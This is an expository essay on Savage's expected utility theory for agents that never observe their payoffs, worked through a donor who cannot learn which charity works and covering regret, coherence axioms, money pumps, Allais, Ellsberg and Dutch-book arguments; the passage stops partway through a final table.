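# Savage's expected utility without payoff feedback: what rationality can require of an agent that never observes its utility

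## Savage's model and the question of feedback

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the choice. In its orthodox form, expected utility theory, the agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where value is judged by the agent itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the best-known normative theory of choice under uncertainty is that of the American statistician Leonard J. Savage. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had outlined a similar result nearly three decades before Savage published his theory in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972).

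Savage's agent ranks its options before it acts, and the theory does not require that it later learn how well things went. In most of the mathematical theory of learning, by contrast, the agent receives a payoff after each action, and theorists judge it by the payoffs it collects. The difference matters whenever someone acts for a result they will never see, as when a person writes a will or gives money to a distant charity. Such a person can surely choose well or badly, but when no payoff is ever observed, it is less obvious what makes a choice good or bad, and therefore what rationality can require of the agent.

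### States, acts and consequences

Savage uses "the world" to mean whatever the person is uncertain about, which can be as small as a single egg or as large as the history of the universe. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and exactly one state is true. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. Savage's examples include money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

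Savage's own example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook can do one of three things with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away unopened | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

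Savage counts two acts as one if they have the same consequence in every state. If an agent does not know what an act would lead to, Savage includes that uncertainty in the description of the states. For example, a cook who is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet faces four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelet.

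In Savage's model, the description of a consequence must include everything that makes the result good or bad for the person. Savage imagines someone who is about to go on a picnic and can afford either a tennis racket or a bathing suit. He treats buying the racket as an act rather than a consequence, because the racket's worth depends on whether the picnic is near water. The consequences are such things as a swim with friends, or an afternoon on a hot beach with a useless racket.

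The rest of the model comes from preferences between acts. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, which are conditions of consistency, then there is a probability P over states and a utility u over consequences such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

EU(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of the probability of s times the utility of f(s), the consequence of f in that state. The agent's preferences determine the probabilities P uniquely, and determine the utility function u except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. P is the agent's *prior*, its probabilities before it takes any observations into account.

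### What "observing utility" can mean

The expected utility formula contains the utility of every consequence, so in one sense Savage's agent knows how good each consequence is. It can compare a five-egg omelet with a six-egg omelet and a dirty saucer, and it is uncertain only about which state is true. If a six-egg omelet might disappoint, "six-egg omelet" is too coarse a description of a consequence, and the agent should split it into finer ones.

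Finding out which consequence occurred is a different matter, and here the theory is silent. The thrown-away egg shows why. The cook who discards it unopened eats a five-egg omelet in either state. In one state a good egg has gone to waste and in the other it has not, and Savage enters these in his table as two distinct consequences. The cook will never know which of them came about. His introductory example thus already contains an act without *payoff feedback*, that is, without information after the act about the utility obtained. The expected utility of throwing the egg away comes out of the same formula as that of the other two acts. (The cook could have used the saucer and looked, so the omelet is not a case of a *hidden payoff*, about which the agent gets no feedback whatever it does.)

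Savage's model leaves out feedback because of how it treats time. Savage treats the choice of a whole plan as a single decision that provides for all contingencies, and he writes that the person choosing has "nothing" left "for him to wait for". Observations can still matter if they come before a choice, because they add options. Suppose someone will choose between acts f and g after learning whether an event B obtains. Savage rewrites this as one choice among four acts: f in any case, g in any case, f if B obtains and g otherwise, or g if B obtains and f otherwise. Information that arrives after the last decision adds no options, so it plays no part in the problem.

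Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to settle on one plan for a whole life in every detail, because the task is far beyond human power. He thought that even a picnic or a game of chess could not be planned this completely. People instead apply the theory to small worlds taken from the large one, and Savage admitted that he could give no general rule for choosing them.

"Observing utility" can also mean that an outsider watches an agent choose and infers what the agent values. Savage was sympathetic to this approach. He wanted to determine what a person prefers from their decisions between acts rather than from their answers to introspective questions. In his example, a man holding a brown egg and a white egg is offered a dollar if he picks one and it turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. Some economists go further and identify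 preference with choice, a view called "revealed preference". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice.

Developers of AI systems routinely make inferences of this kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several methods, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a model to people's judgements of a system's outputs. The paper points out that all of them assume a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Even when such an inference succeeds, it gives the agent no information about what its own choices brought about. An analyst with a complete record of somebody's charitable gifts might reconstruct the giver's utility function exactly and still not know whether the gifts did any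 good.

### A donor who only gets thank-you notes

Criteria of rationality can be compared on the same small example. Each year a donor gives a fixed sum to charity A, to charity B or to a mixed fund. Only one of the charities works, and it is the same one every year. The donor receives the same thank-you note whatever they do. The donor's prior is 0.7 that A works and 0.3 that B does. The table shows the utility of one year's gift in each state, with its expected utility in the last column.

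| Gift | A works | B works | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Charity B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Mixed fund | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

For the mixed fund, the sum is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31. Charity A's sum is much higher because it is more likely to work than the other charity and would do more good if it did. The mixed fund does some good in either state, but less than half of what the same money would do if it all went to the charity that works.

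As with the picnic, the consequence of a gift has to include what happens to the people the charity serves, because the donor cares about the good the gift does. Every consequence also includes the note, which is always the same. The donor knows exactly how good each entry in the table is but never learns which column is the true one. No choice of gift can change that, so the payoff is hidden in the full sense. Someone with access to the charities' accounts might well find out which one works, but the donor, by stipulation, has no such access.

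### Reward, policy and regret

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts step by step and should make the sum of its *rewards* large, where a reward is a number assigned to one step. In the donor's case a step is a year, and the reward rₜ in year t is the utility of that year's gift in the true state. Adding up the years is an additional assumption. Savage's model does not need it, because ten years of giving can count as one long consequence, but it is harmless here.

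In most of reinforcement learning, the reward both measures how well the agent is doing and provides the signal from which it learns. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the central component of reinforcement learning as a reward function that provides immediate payoff, and lists supplying update signals among the requirements for anything that could play the role of reward in humans. The donor's problem separates the two roles, because each gift has a definite reward but the donor receives no signal of it.

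*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses one intermediate arrangement, called active online learning, in which the agent gets feedback only when it asks. This arrangement isn't available to the donor, who has nobody to ask.

A *policy* is a rule that selects an action for every possible history of observations. If the donor receives only identical notes, she can see only one history, so a policy without randomization is a schedule of gifts fixed in advance. Over two years there are nine such schedules. Suppose instead that a truthful report of the good done followed each gift. Each gift could then produce two different reports, one for each state, and the second gift could depend on the report, which makes 27 policies. One of them is to give to A in the first year, stay with A if the report shows 1, and switch to B if it shows 0. This policy yields 2 if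 A works and 0.5 if B works, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55. The best schedule without reports, A in both years, has an expected utility of 1.4. For Savage the switching policy is one more act, and it is available only because the report comes in time to affect a decision.

Write V(π, s) for the total reward over T years when the donor follows policy π and the true state is s (or the average total, if π involves chance). Write V*(s) for the highest total that any policy achieves in s. The *regret* of π in state s is the shortfall:

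R(π, s) = V*(s) − V(π, s)

The standard of comparison is severe. It is the policy of someone who knew the true state from the start, and who would give to A every year if A works and to B every year if B works. *Bayesian regret* is the average of this shortfall over the agent's prior:

BR(π) = Σₛ P(s) · R(π, s)

For a single year the figures are as follows.

| Gift | Regret if A works | Regret if B works | Bayesian regret |
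|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Charity B | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Mixed fund | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.54 |

A donor who will learn the true state before giving can expect to do 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 units of good. The Bayesian regret of each gift in the table is this benchmark minus the gift's expected utility. In general, the benchmark does not depend on the policy, so a policy has the least Bayesian regret exactly when it has the greatest expected utility. A donor who gets no feedback can still calculate the last column of the table, but can never calculate the regret that a gift actually incurred, because that depends on the true state.

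Feedback matters when theorists want to guarantee that regret stays small. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022) describe a growing mathematical literature on the efficiency of reinforcement learning agents, which typically states its guarantees either as sample complexity, roughly the amount of experience an agent needs before it performs well, or as regret bounds. A regret bound is a proven limit on an algorithm's regret, usually one that grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. An agent that sees its payoffs can achieve this by trying actions and dropping those that do badly. This method depends on feedback, even though the definition of regret doesn't mention it.

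### The exchange between Demski and Kosoy

In 2019 Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, two researchers on the mathematical theory of agents, ran into this question during a longer argument about something else. Demski had asked why an agent that ultimately wants reward should predict its observations, when it could instead keep a set of strategies and score each by the average reward it had earned. He thought this alternative missed something important about intelligence, since an agent can learn a great deal about the world just by watching. He saw prediction as a stand-in for the task that matters, one that supplies plenty of feedback and where success somehow carries over.

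He added that learning from reward assumes some feedback about utility. Without it, an agent can judge hypotheses only by their predictions and infer what it can about utility. He called this "a dire situation for learning theory", though one in which it still makes sense to talk about rational agency.

Kosoy did not find the situation dire. She studies agents through the criteria they satisfy, chiefly regret bounds, and she replied that she had already formalized a similar situation. In her version, the agent can get feedback about its utility, but not always and not without giving something up. She compared the remaining case, utility that nothing could ever reveal, to the flying spaghetti monster, and was not sure it was interesting to study.

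Demski answered that he had meant a setting like Savage's, with no particular assumption about whether utility is observable. He claimed only that there is "some notion of rationality to be studied in such cases", not that the setting had much bearing on their discussion. He also took back his wording, because he did not want to narrow in advance what learning theory can usefully discuss. He said it would have been more accurate to speak of a dire situation for reinforcement learning.

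Learning theory also covers prediction, and a forecaster gets feedback whenever a new observation comes in, with or without a payoff. An agent with hidden payoffs can therefore still learn about anything its observations bear on. How much this helps depends on the case. The donor's case is close to the worst possible, because "A works" and "B works" both predict the same thank-you note with certainty, so no number of notes can provide evidence for one over the other.

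Kosoy later acknowledged that one of her own criteria could cover the unobservable case. It measures an AI system's regret against an ideal agent that has all of the user's knowledge, rather than against one that knows the true environment. She suggested that a user could communicate to the system a picture of a world whose rewards depend on its state but never appear in any observation. In the donor's case, a gift to A falls short by 0.5 if B is the charity that works and the benchmark is someone who knows this. The gift does not fall short of an ideal agent that knows only what the donor knows, because that agent would also start from 0.7 and give to A.

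## Coherence of preferences

Savage's theory requires an agent's preferences to be *coherent*, or consistent with one another, which for Savage means that they satisfy seven axioms. We can check whether an agent is coherent if we know how it ranks acts before it performs any of them. The check requires neither an ideal agent as a benchmark nor a report of results.

### The seven axioms

In the table below, f ≽ g means that the agent finds act f at least as good as act g, and f ≻ g means that it strictly prefers f. An *event* is a set of states, such as the states in which the egg is good. The act (f, A, g) has the consequences of f if event A happens and those of g otherwise. The letters w, x, y and z stand for consequences, and also for the *constant acts* that produce those consequences in every state. An event is *null* if the agent never cares what its acts lead to in that event, which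 amounts to giving it probability zero. The formal versions of P1 to P6 come from Denti's lecture notes, *Subjective Expected Utility* (2015).

| Axiom | In words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts. If f is at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h. | ≽ is complete and transitive |
| P2 | If two acts agree outside event A, the preference between them does not depend on what they agree on there. | (f, A, h) ≽ (g, A, h) exactly when (f, A, h′) ≽ (g, A, h′) |
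| P3 | A better consequence is better in every event that is not null. | x ≽ y exactly when (x, A, f) ≽ (y, A, f) |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | If x ≻ y and w ≻ z, then (x, A, y) ≽ (x, B, y) exactly when (w, A, z) ≽ (w, B, z) |
| P5 | The agent is not indifferent between all acts. | f ≻ g for some f and g |
| P6 | The states divide into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing one act on one of them does not overturn a strict preference. | If f ≻ g, then for any h there are events A₁, …, Aₙ that divide up the states, with (h, Aᵢ, f) ≻ g and f ≻ (h, Aᵢ, g) for every i |
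| P7 | If, given A, f is at least as good as every single consequence that g could have, then f is at least as good as g given A. The same holds for "at most as good". | If f ≽ g(s) given A for every s in A, then f ≽ g given A; likewise for ≼ |

P7 is a technical axiom, which the theory needs only when there are infinitely many consequences.

Nothing in the right-hand column represents an observation or a moment when the agent learns which state is true. "Given A" means that the agent compares two acts after altering them so that they agree outside A, not that the agent has learned that A happened. Savage explained P2 informally through what a person would choose if they knew that an event had happened, but he left knowledge out of the axiom because it would have been a new undefined notion that required further postulates. A donor who receives the same thank-you note every year can therefore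 still satisfy all seven axioms.

P6 needs more states than the donor's table has. Denti points out that Savage's theory does not apply when there are finitely many states, because then some events cannot be divided. The usual remedy is to describe the states in more detail. If each state also includes the results of an endless series of coin tosses, "A works" becomes a set of states that the agent can divide into pieces as small as it likes.

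### The sure-thing principle

P2 is known as the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election matters. He would buy if the Democrat were going to win, and also if the Republican were, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

The axiom itself is a little more general. Suppose the donor pays by bank transfer and transfers sometimes fail, equally often for both charities and regardless of which one works. Some banks refund failed transfers and others do not.

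| Act | The transfer succeeds | The transfer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Charity A, bank with refunds | gift to A | money back |
| Charity B, bank with refunds | gift to B | money back |
| Charity A, bank without refunds | gift to A | money lost |
| Charity B, bank without refunds | gift to B | money lost |

If the donor prefers A to B at the bank with refunds, P2 requires the same preference at the other bank, because her choice of charity doesn't affect whether she gets her money back when a transfer fails. This holds however much she cares about the refund. If a transfer succeeds with probability q, the expected utility of giving to A exceeds that of giving to B by q × (0.7 − 0.15) = 0.55q at either bank, because the term for a failed transfer is the same for both charities and cancels.

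### From preferences to probability and utility

Savage proved his theorem about expected utility in two stages.

The first stage extracts probabilities from bets, as in Savage's example of the brown and white eggs. An agent considers A more likely than B if it would rather bet on A than on B, where winning either bet yields x and losing yields a worse consequence y. P4 guarantees that the ranking would be the same with another pair of prizes. This orders the events but doesn't yet assign them probabilities. To do that, Denti uses P6 to divide the states into 2ⁿ events that the agent considers equally likely, so each must have probability 1/2ⁿ. Any other event can then be measured by comparing it with groups of these events.

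Ten tosses of a fair coin give the donor 1,024 equally likely sequences to compare with A. She would rather bet that A works than that the tosses produce one of 716 given sequences, but with 717 sequences she would rather bet on the tosses. Her probability that A works therefore lies between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or roughly between 0.699 and 0.700. More tosses narrow the range, and in the limit only 0.7 remains. The same procedure works for every event, so the preferences allow only one P.

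The second stage is to find the utilities. Once events have probabilities, each act amounts to a lottery, a list of consequences with a probability for each. Savage showed that the agent must be indifferent between two acts that amount to the same lottery. He could then use a method from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theory of choice between lotteries. This method assigns utility 0 to the worst consequence and utility 1 to the best. A consequence then has utility 0.5 if the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a fair coin for the best or the worst. In the donor's table, the good that charity B does when it works has utility 0.5, because she is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a fair coin for either the good that A can do or no good at all.

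The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Replacing u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, leaves every preference unchanged. If the donor multiplies her utilities by 10 and adds 3, the expected utilities of A, B and the mixed fund become 10, 4.5 and 6.1, in the same order as before. Other changes to the utilities can reverse preferences between options, even if they keep the consequences in the same order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 0.6 chance of rain. With utilities of 0 for getting wet, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 10 for walking dry without one, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

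The proof also relies on assumptions that Savage did not list among his axioms. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, examine the assumption that every consequence has its constant act. Their example is a traveller who flies to a nearby city. "Arrived by plane" is one possible consequence, but it is impossible in the state where the airline has cancelled the flight. The assumption nevertheless requires the traveller to rank an act that would bring it about in that state too. Likewise, the donor must rank an imaginary gift that achieves what A achieves when it works, even in the state where A does not work. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough as long as each act has only finitely many possible consequences. (Whether a consequence can be worth different amounts in different states is a separate difficulty.)

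### The money pump

The theorem does not explain why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The best-known argument for transitivity is the *money-pump argument*. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes its general form, in which an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face.

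Suppose that the donor prefers charity A to charity B, B to the mixed fund, and the mixed fund to A. She holds a pledge card made out to A, and a broker offers to exchange it. She swaps A for the mixed fund, then the mixed fund for B, and finally pays a coin to swap B for A. She is back where she started with one coin fewer. The argument has five premises:

1. The donor's preferences run in a circle, as described.
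2. A strict preference has some margin, so there is a fee small enough that she would rather have A and pay it than have B.
3. At each offer, she considers only the options still open to her and follows her preferences among them.
4. She knows the whole series of offers in advance.
5. If an otherwise rational agent knowingly pays for what it could have kept for free, there is something wrong with its preferences.

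This simple version of the argument fails because of the fourth premise. A donor who looks ahead sees that, once she holds the card for B, she will pay to get A back. So when the broker offers B for the mixed fund, she is choosing between the mixed fund and A minus a coin. She prefers the mixed fund, so she declines and pays nothing.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) answers this with a different series of offers. The donor again starts with the card for A. The broker first offers to let her keep it for a coin. If she declines, he offers B for free, and if she declines that, he offers the mixed fund for free. Accepting any offer ends the trading, and declining all three leaves her with A and all her coins.

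The donor works backwards. At the last offer she would take the mixed fund, which she prefers to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and the mixed fund, and she would take B. This makes the opening offer a choice between A minus a coin and B, so she pays the coin. Looking ahead now costs her money. Because accepting any offer ends the trading, the argument also doesn't need to assume that she would keep choosing rationally after an irrational choice.

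The donor ends up with the card she started with and one coin fewer, so she is worse off in both states. She knows which card she holds and how many coins she has, and the broker needs to know only her preferences, so neither needs to know which charity works. A money pump can therefore expose incoherence even when payoffs are hidden. But because the argument depends on a loss in both states, it doesn't show that choosing a gift that does badly in one state and well in the other is incoherent.

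Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) object in *Rationality of Belief* that victims of money pumps mistakenly model A, B and the mixed fund as final results when these are only stages in a series of trades, and that people would notice the problem long before they were ruined. This is a fair criticism of the simple version, but it is weaker against Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's version, in which the donor foresees every offer and still pays.

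She could escape by planning to decline every offer and sticking to that plan, which means giving up the third premise. But at the last offer she would then have to keep A and turn down the mixed fund, although she prefers the mixed fund and has nothing further to gain by refusing it.

She could also say that A minus a coin is worse when she could have had A for free, and that she then prefers B to it. Gustafsson replies that if agents may describe outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices will count as irrational. He would treat two outcomes as different only if rationality does not require indifference between them. The argument therefore depends partly on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, and not only on consistency.

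The argument is also limited in scope. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic money pump covers only cycles of strict preference, while transitivity can fail in other ways, for instance when some comparisons are ties. Gustafsson constructs further pumps for completeness, the remaining cases of transitivity and a version of the sure-thing principle. He finds only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity, which corresponds roughly to P6.

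### How little coherence rules out

Let p be the donor's probability that A works. A gift to A then has an expected utility of p, a gift to B has 0.5 × (1 − p), and a gift to the mixed fund has 0.4p + 0.1 × (1 − p). Charity A is best if p is above 1/3, and B is best if p is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, A and B tie at about 0.33, while the mixed fund has 0.2.

With these utilities, coherence rules out choosing the mixed fund, because no prior makes it the best choice. The notes never change p, so a donor who alternates between A and B can be coherent only if her p is exactly 1/3. But always giving to A is coherent, and so is always giving to B. If A is the charity that works, a donor who always gives to B satisfies every axiom even though her gifts do no good.

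Gilboa and colleagues make the same complaint about people who do get evidence. They imagine a graduate student who is certain he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates correctly and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his talent. He is deluded even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so coherence is not sufficient for rationality. Some evidence could change the student's mind if his probability were below 1, but no relevant evidence ever reaches the donor, so the donor's beliefs go uncorrected whatever they are.

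A defender of Savage can answer that the axioms are meant only to test consistency. Economists do not say which tastes are rational, and on this view they should not say which beliefs are either. Gilboa and colleagues think beliefs are different from tastes, because somebody who buys a painting can be wrong about the probability that it will be stolen but not about whether it pleases them. They sort beliefs into three groups: those a person can justify by evidence, those that evidence merely fails to contradict, and those that evidence contradicts, which they call irrational. The student's belief is in the third group. The distinction does not help much with the donor, because unless she knew something about the charities beforehand, 0.7 and 0.1 both belong in the second.

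### Reasonable people who violate the axioms

Other critics find the axioms too strict. The most famous counterexample comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Savage presented it as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
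| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which violates the sure-thing principle. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4, so the principle requires each preference to depend only on the first eleven tickets. On those tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. No utilities for the prizes can produce both preferences.

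Savage admitted that he had felt both preferences. After setting out the tickets, he reversed his choice between Gambles 3 and 4 and thought he had corrected a mistake. Others defend the original preferences. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune and will know it. If that knowledge hurts, it is part of the consequence, and getting nothing under Gamble 2 is worse than getting nothing under Gamble 4. The preferences then no longer violate P2. This defence works only if the loser finds out, so it fails where payoffs are hidden. A donor who prefers a certain good to a gamble, and who will never learn the result, has to claim that certainty is worth something in itself.

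Daniel Ellsberg devised another counterexample. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the known urn when betting on red and also when betting on black. No probabilities fit this pattern, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a probability below 1/2, but the two must add up to 1.

Gilboa and colleagues show how this conflicts with P2. If one ball is drawn from each urn, the two bets on red have the same result whenever the balls match in colour, since both win on two reds and both lose on two blacks. If these results are switched, so that both bets lose on two reds and win on two blacks, the bet on red from the known urn becomes a bet on black from the unknown urn, and the bet on red from the unknown urn becomes a bet on black from the known urn. By P2, anyone who prefers the known urn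 for red must then prefer the unknown urn for black.

Gilboa and colleagues' deeper objection concerns where a prior comes from. If the states describe everything that could be relevant, they already include any information that might support a prior, so the prior has to express what the agent believed before receiving that information. Symmetry can sometimes help the agent choose a prior, as with a coin. But a Martian who knows nothing about wars on Earth has no reason to put the probability of one at 50 per cent, and Gilboa and colleagues think it more rational for him to admit ignorance. They apply the same argument to the completeness half of P1. Completeness only requires the agent to have a preference, whereas the other main axioms give reasons for a preference based on the agent's other preferences.

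The standard reply is that people have to choose anyway. The donor gives something every year, and giving to A could count as preferring A. But that choice shows only that her p is at least 1/3, if she has a p at all. She can have good reason to give to A and still be unable to choose between 0.5 and 0.9 as its value.

Another reply in defense of completeness uses money pumps. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, or between A plus a coin and B. It may swap A and the coin for B, then swap B for A alone, and so lose the coin for nothing. But it does not have to make these swaps, and a cautious agent could refuse them, so the case for completeness is weaker than the case against circular preferences.

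### Being representable and being a maximizer

Even if the axioms are correct, it takes a further step to conclude that people should maximize expected utility. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that this step fails. The theorem shows that a coherent agent can be *represented* as a maximizer, but the utilities in that representation need not match what the agent actually wants. In their example, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. His behaviour may fit that of a puritan who maximizes expected utility, so the theorem gives no reason to call him irrational, even though he has acted against his own desires.

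The same preferences can also be represented with degrees of belief that are not probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, or with infinity if p is 1. For the donor, 0.7 becomes about 1.33 and 0.3 becomes about −0.57. The new numbers put events in the same order, so she could hold them as degrees of belief and still prefer to bet on whichever event she believes in more.

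Meacham and Weisberg argue that if beliefs and utilities are defined as whatever the theorem extracts from preferences, "maximize expected utility" is empty advice, because every coherent agent already follows it by definition. Requiring people only to behave *as if* they maximized expected utility adds little to the requirement that their preferences satisfy the axioms, which was the assumption at the start.

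Suppose the donor is in fact 70 per cent confident in A and cares only about the good her gifts do, but gives to B every year out of habit. Her gifts match those of a coherent donor whose p is below 1/3, and she will never see a result that shows her something is wrong. Criticising her therefore requires a rule that people should act on the beliefs and values they actually have.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes probabilities and utilities as given and asks which preferences they require. He begins with a restricted dominance principle, which covers cases where one act is clearly better than another, and then adds cases where an agent ought to be indifferent. If one ought to prefer f to g and be indifferent between g and h, then one ought to prefer f to h.

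The donor's choice between A and B illustrates the method. We can divide her uncertainty into ten equally likely cases, with A working in seven and B in three. A gift to B yields 0.5 in the three cases where B works and nothing in the rest. If it does not matter which equally likely cases a result falls in, she should be indifferent between this gift and an imaginary one that yields 0.5 in three of the cases where A works and nothing in the rest. A gift to A yields 1 in those three cases and at least as much as the imaginary gift in the others. She should therefore prefer A to the imaginary gift, and so to B.

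The mixed fund does slightly better than A in the three cases where A does nothing, so to compare them she must also accept the principle that a gain in one case can make up for an equal loss in another, equally likely case. Someone who sides with Allais can reject this principle and keep the rest. Easwaran counts this as an advantage of his approach, since the theorist need not start again from new axioms when a problem case arises. The resulting ranking may leave some pairs of acts uncompared, but later additions never reverse an earlier comparison.

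Easwaran also rejects the older argument that maximizing expected utility gives the best results in the long run. That argument relies on many independent trials, whose average result is very likely to come close to the expected value. The donor's trials are not independent, even if she gives for a thousand years, because the same charity works every year. Her gifts to A will average either 1 or 0, not the expected value of 0.7.

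On Easwaran's account, the donor who gives to B out of habit is making a mistake, because her own probabilities and utilities require her to give to A. A donor who is 90 per cent confident in B for no reason is still required to give to B forever, so one can object only to her beliefs, not to her giving.

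## What probability and utility mean when no bet is settled

If one can object only to a donor's beliefs, we need to know what it means for her to have them. Savage derives the donor's probability of 0.7 from her bets. But nobody ever finds out which charity works, so nobody can settle a bet on it.

### The Dutch-book argument

The best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability also relies on bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to a passing remark by Ramsey. The argument assumes that a person's confidence fixes the price they consider fair for a bet. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that A works would buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A works. Hajek defines a *Dutch book* as a set of bets bought or sold at prices that guarantee a net loss.

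Suppose the donor knows that exactly one charity works, but her confidence is 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B. She pays 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A works and 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if B works. Exactly one ticket wins, so she loses 10 cents either way. If her confidence is 0.7 in A and 0.2 in B, she sells a bookie both tickets for 90 cents and has to pay out $1. She avoids a sure loss only if her two confidence levels add up to 1.

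The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result. *De Finetti's bets on partially evaluated Kripke frames*, by Flaminio and Hosni, sets out his version formally. An agent publishes a price for every event and must accept any number of bets at those prices. A gambler chooses which side of each bet to take, so the agent cannot gain by setting prices too high or too low. The agent is safe from a sure loss exactly when the prices satisfy the axioms of probability.

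### Bets that never pay out

These calculations assume that someone eventually pays the holder of the winning ticket. If nobody ever learns which charity works, the donor who bought tickets at 70 and 40 cents loses $1.10. But a donor who bought them at 70 and 30 cents, consistent with the laws of probability, loses her dollar too. Sellers keep everything they receive, whatever their prices add up to. Berkovitz concludes in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that betting cannot distinguish coherent from incoherent beliefs about events that nobody can verify. De Finetti later preferred a method that penalizes a stated probability according to its distance from the truth. Nobody can calculate that penalty without knowing the truth, and Berkovitz thinks this method cannot distinguish such beliefs either.

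De Finetti assigned probabilities only to verifiable events. He counted something as an event only if people had agreed in advance what would verify or disprove it. Berkovitz explains this requirement by de Finetti's view that probabilities are instruments for managing uncertainty. Expectations about something nobody can verify do not help anyone manage uncertainty.

Flaminio and Hosni prove a stricter result. They model the bettors' knowledge as a network of situations, in each of which only some propositions have a known truth value. If a proposition has no known truth value in any situation the bettors can reach, the only price that avoids a sure loss is zero. At any higher price, a gambler can sell the agent a ticket and never have to pay out.

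In the donor's case, this means a price of zero for "A works" and zero for "B works". She is certain that one of them is true, so these prices make no sense as probabilities. Flaminio and Hosni conclude that bets for money cannot define rational degrees of belief in such propositions. They conjecture that bets with immaterial stakes, such as a person's word, might justify a positive value.

Whether a claim qualifies as an event depends largely on who must be able to verify it. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti considered verifiability a vague notion and accepted highly theoretical or idealized forms of it. An auditor with access to the charities' accounts could find out which one works, so "A works" might qualify as an event even though the donor will never learn whether it is true.

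The auditor could also settle the bets by secretly paying the winnings to a stranger whose welfare the donor cares about. If he paid the donor herself, she would learn the true state and her payoffs would no longer be hidden. She can work out in advance that, at prices of 70 and 40 cents, she would pay $1.10 for the stranger to receive $1, whichever charity works. The Dutch-book argument therefore requires that the payment happen and that the donor care about it, but not that she observe it.

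This fits Savage's model, in which a bet is an act like any other. A probability of 0.7 then means that the donor is indifferent between the stranger receiving $1 if A works and the stranger receiving a lottery ticket with a 70 per cent chance of winning $1. This reading is hard to defend if not even an imaginary auditor could settle whether A works. The donor might still have a definite degree of confidence. Berkovitz argues that de Finetti saw betting as a way to measure existing opinions, not to define them, and failing to measure an opinion doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

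### The same choices with a different prior

Another problem remains even when bets do pay out. Suppose the donor has a neighbour who thinks charities A and B are equally likely to work. The neighbour values every result 1.4 times as much as the donor does if A works, and 0.6 times as much if B works.

| Gift | Neighbour's utility if A works | Neighbour's utility if B works | Expected utility at 0.5 each |
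|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 1.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Charity B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Mixed fund | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

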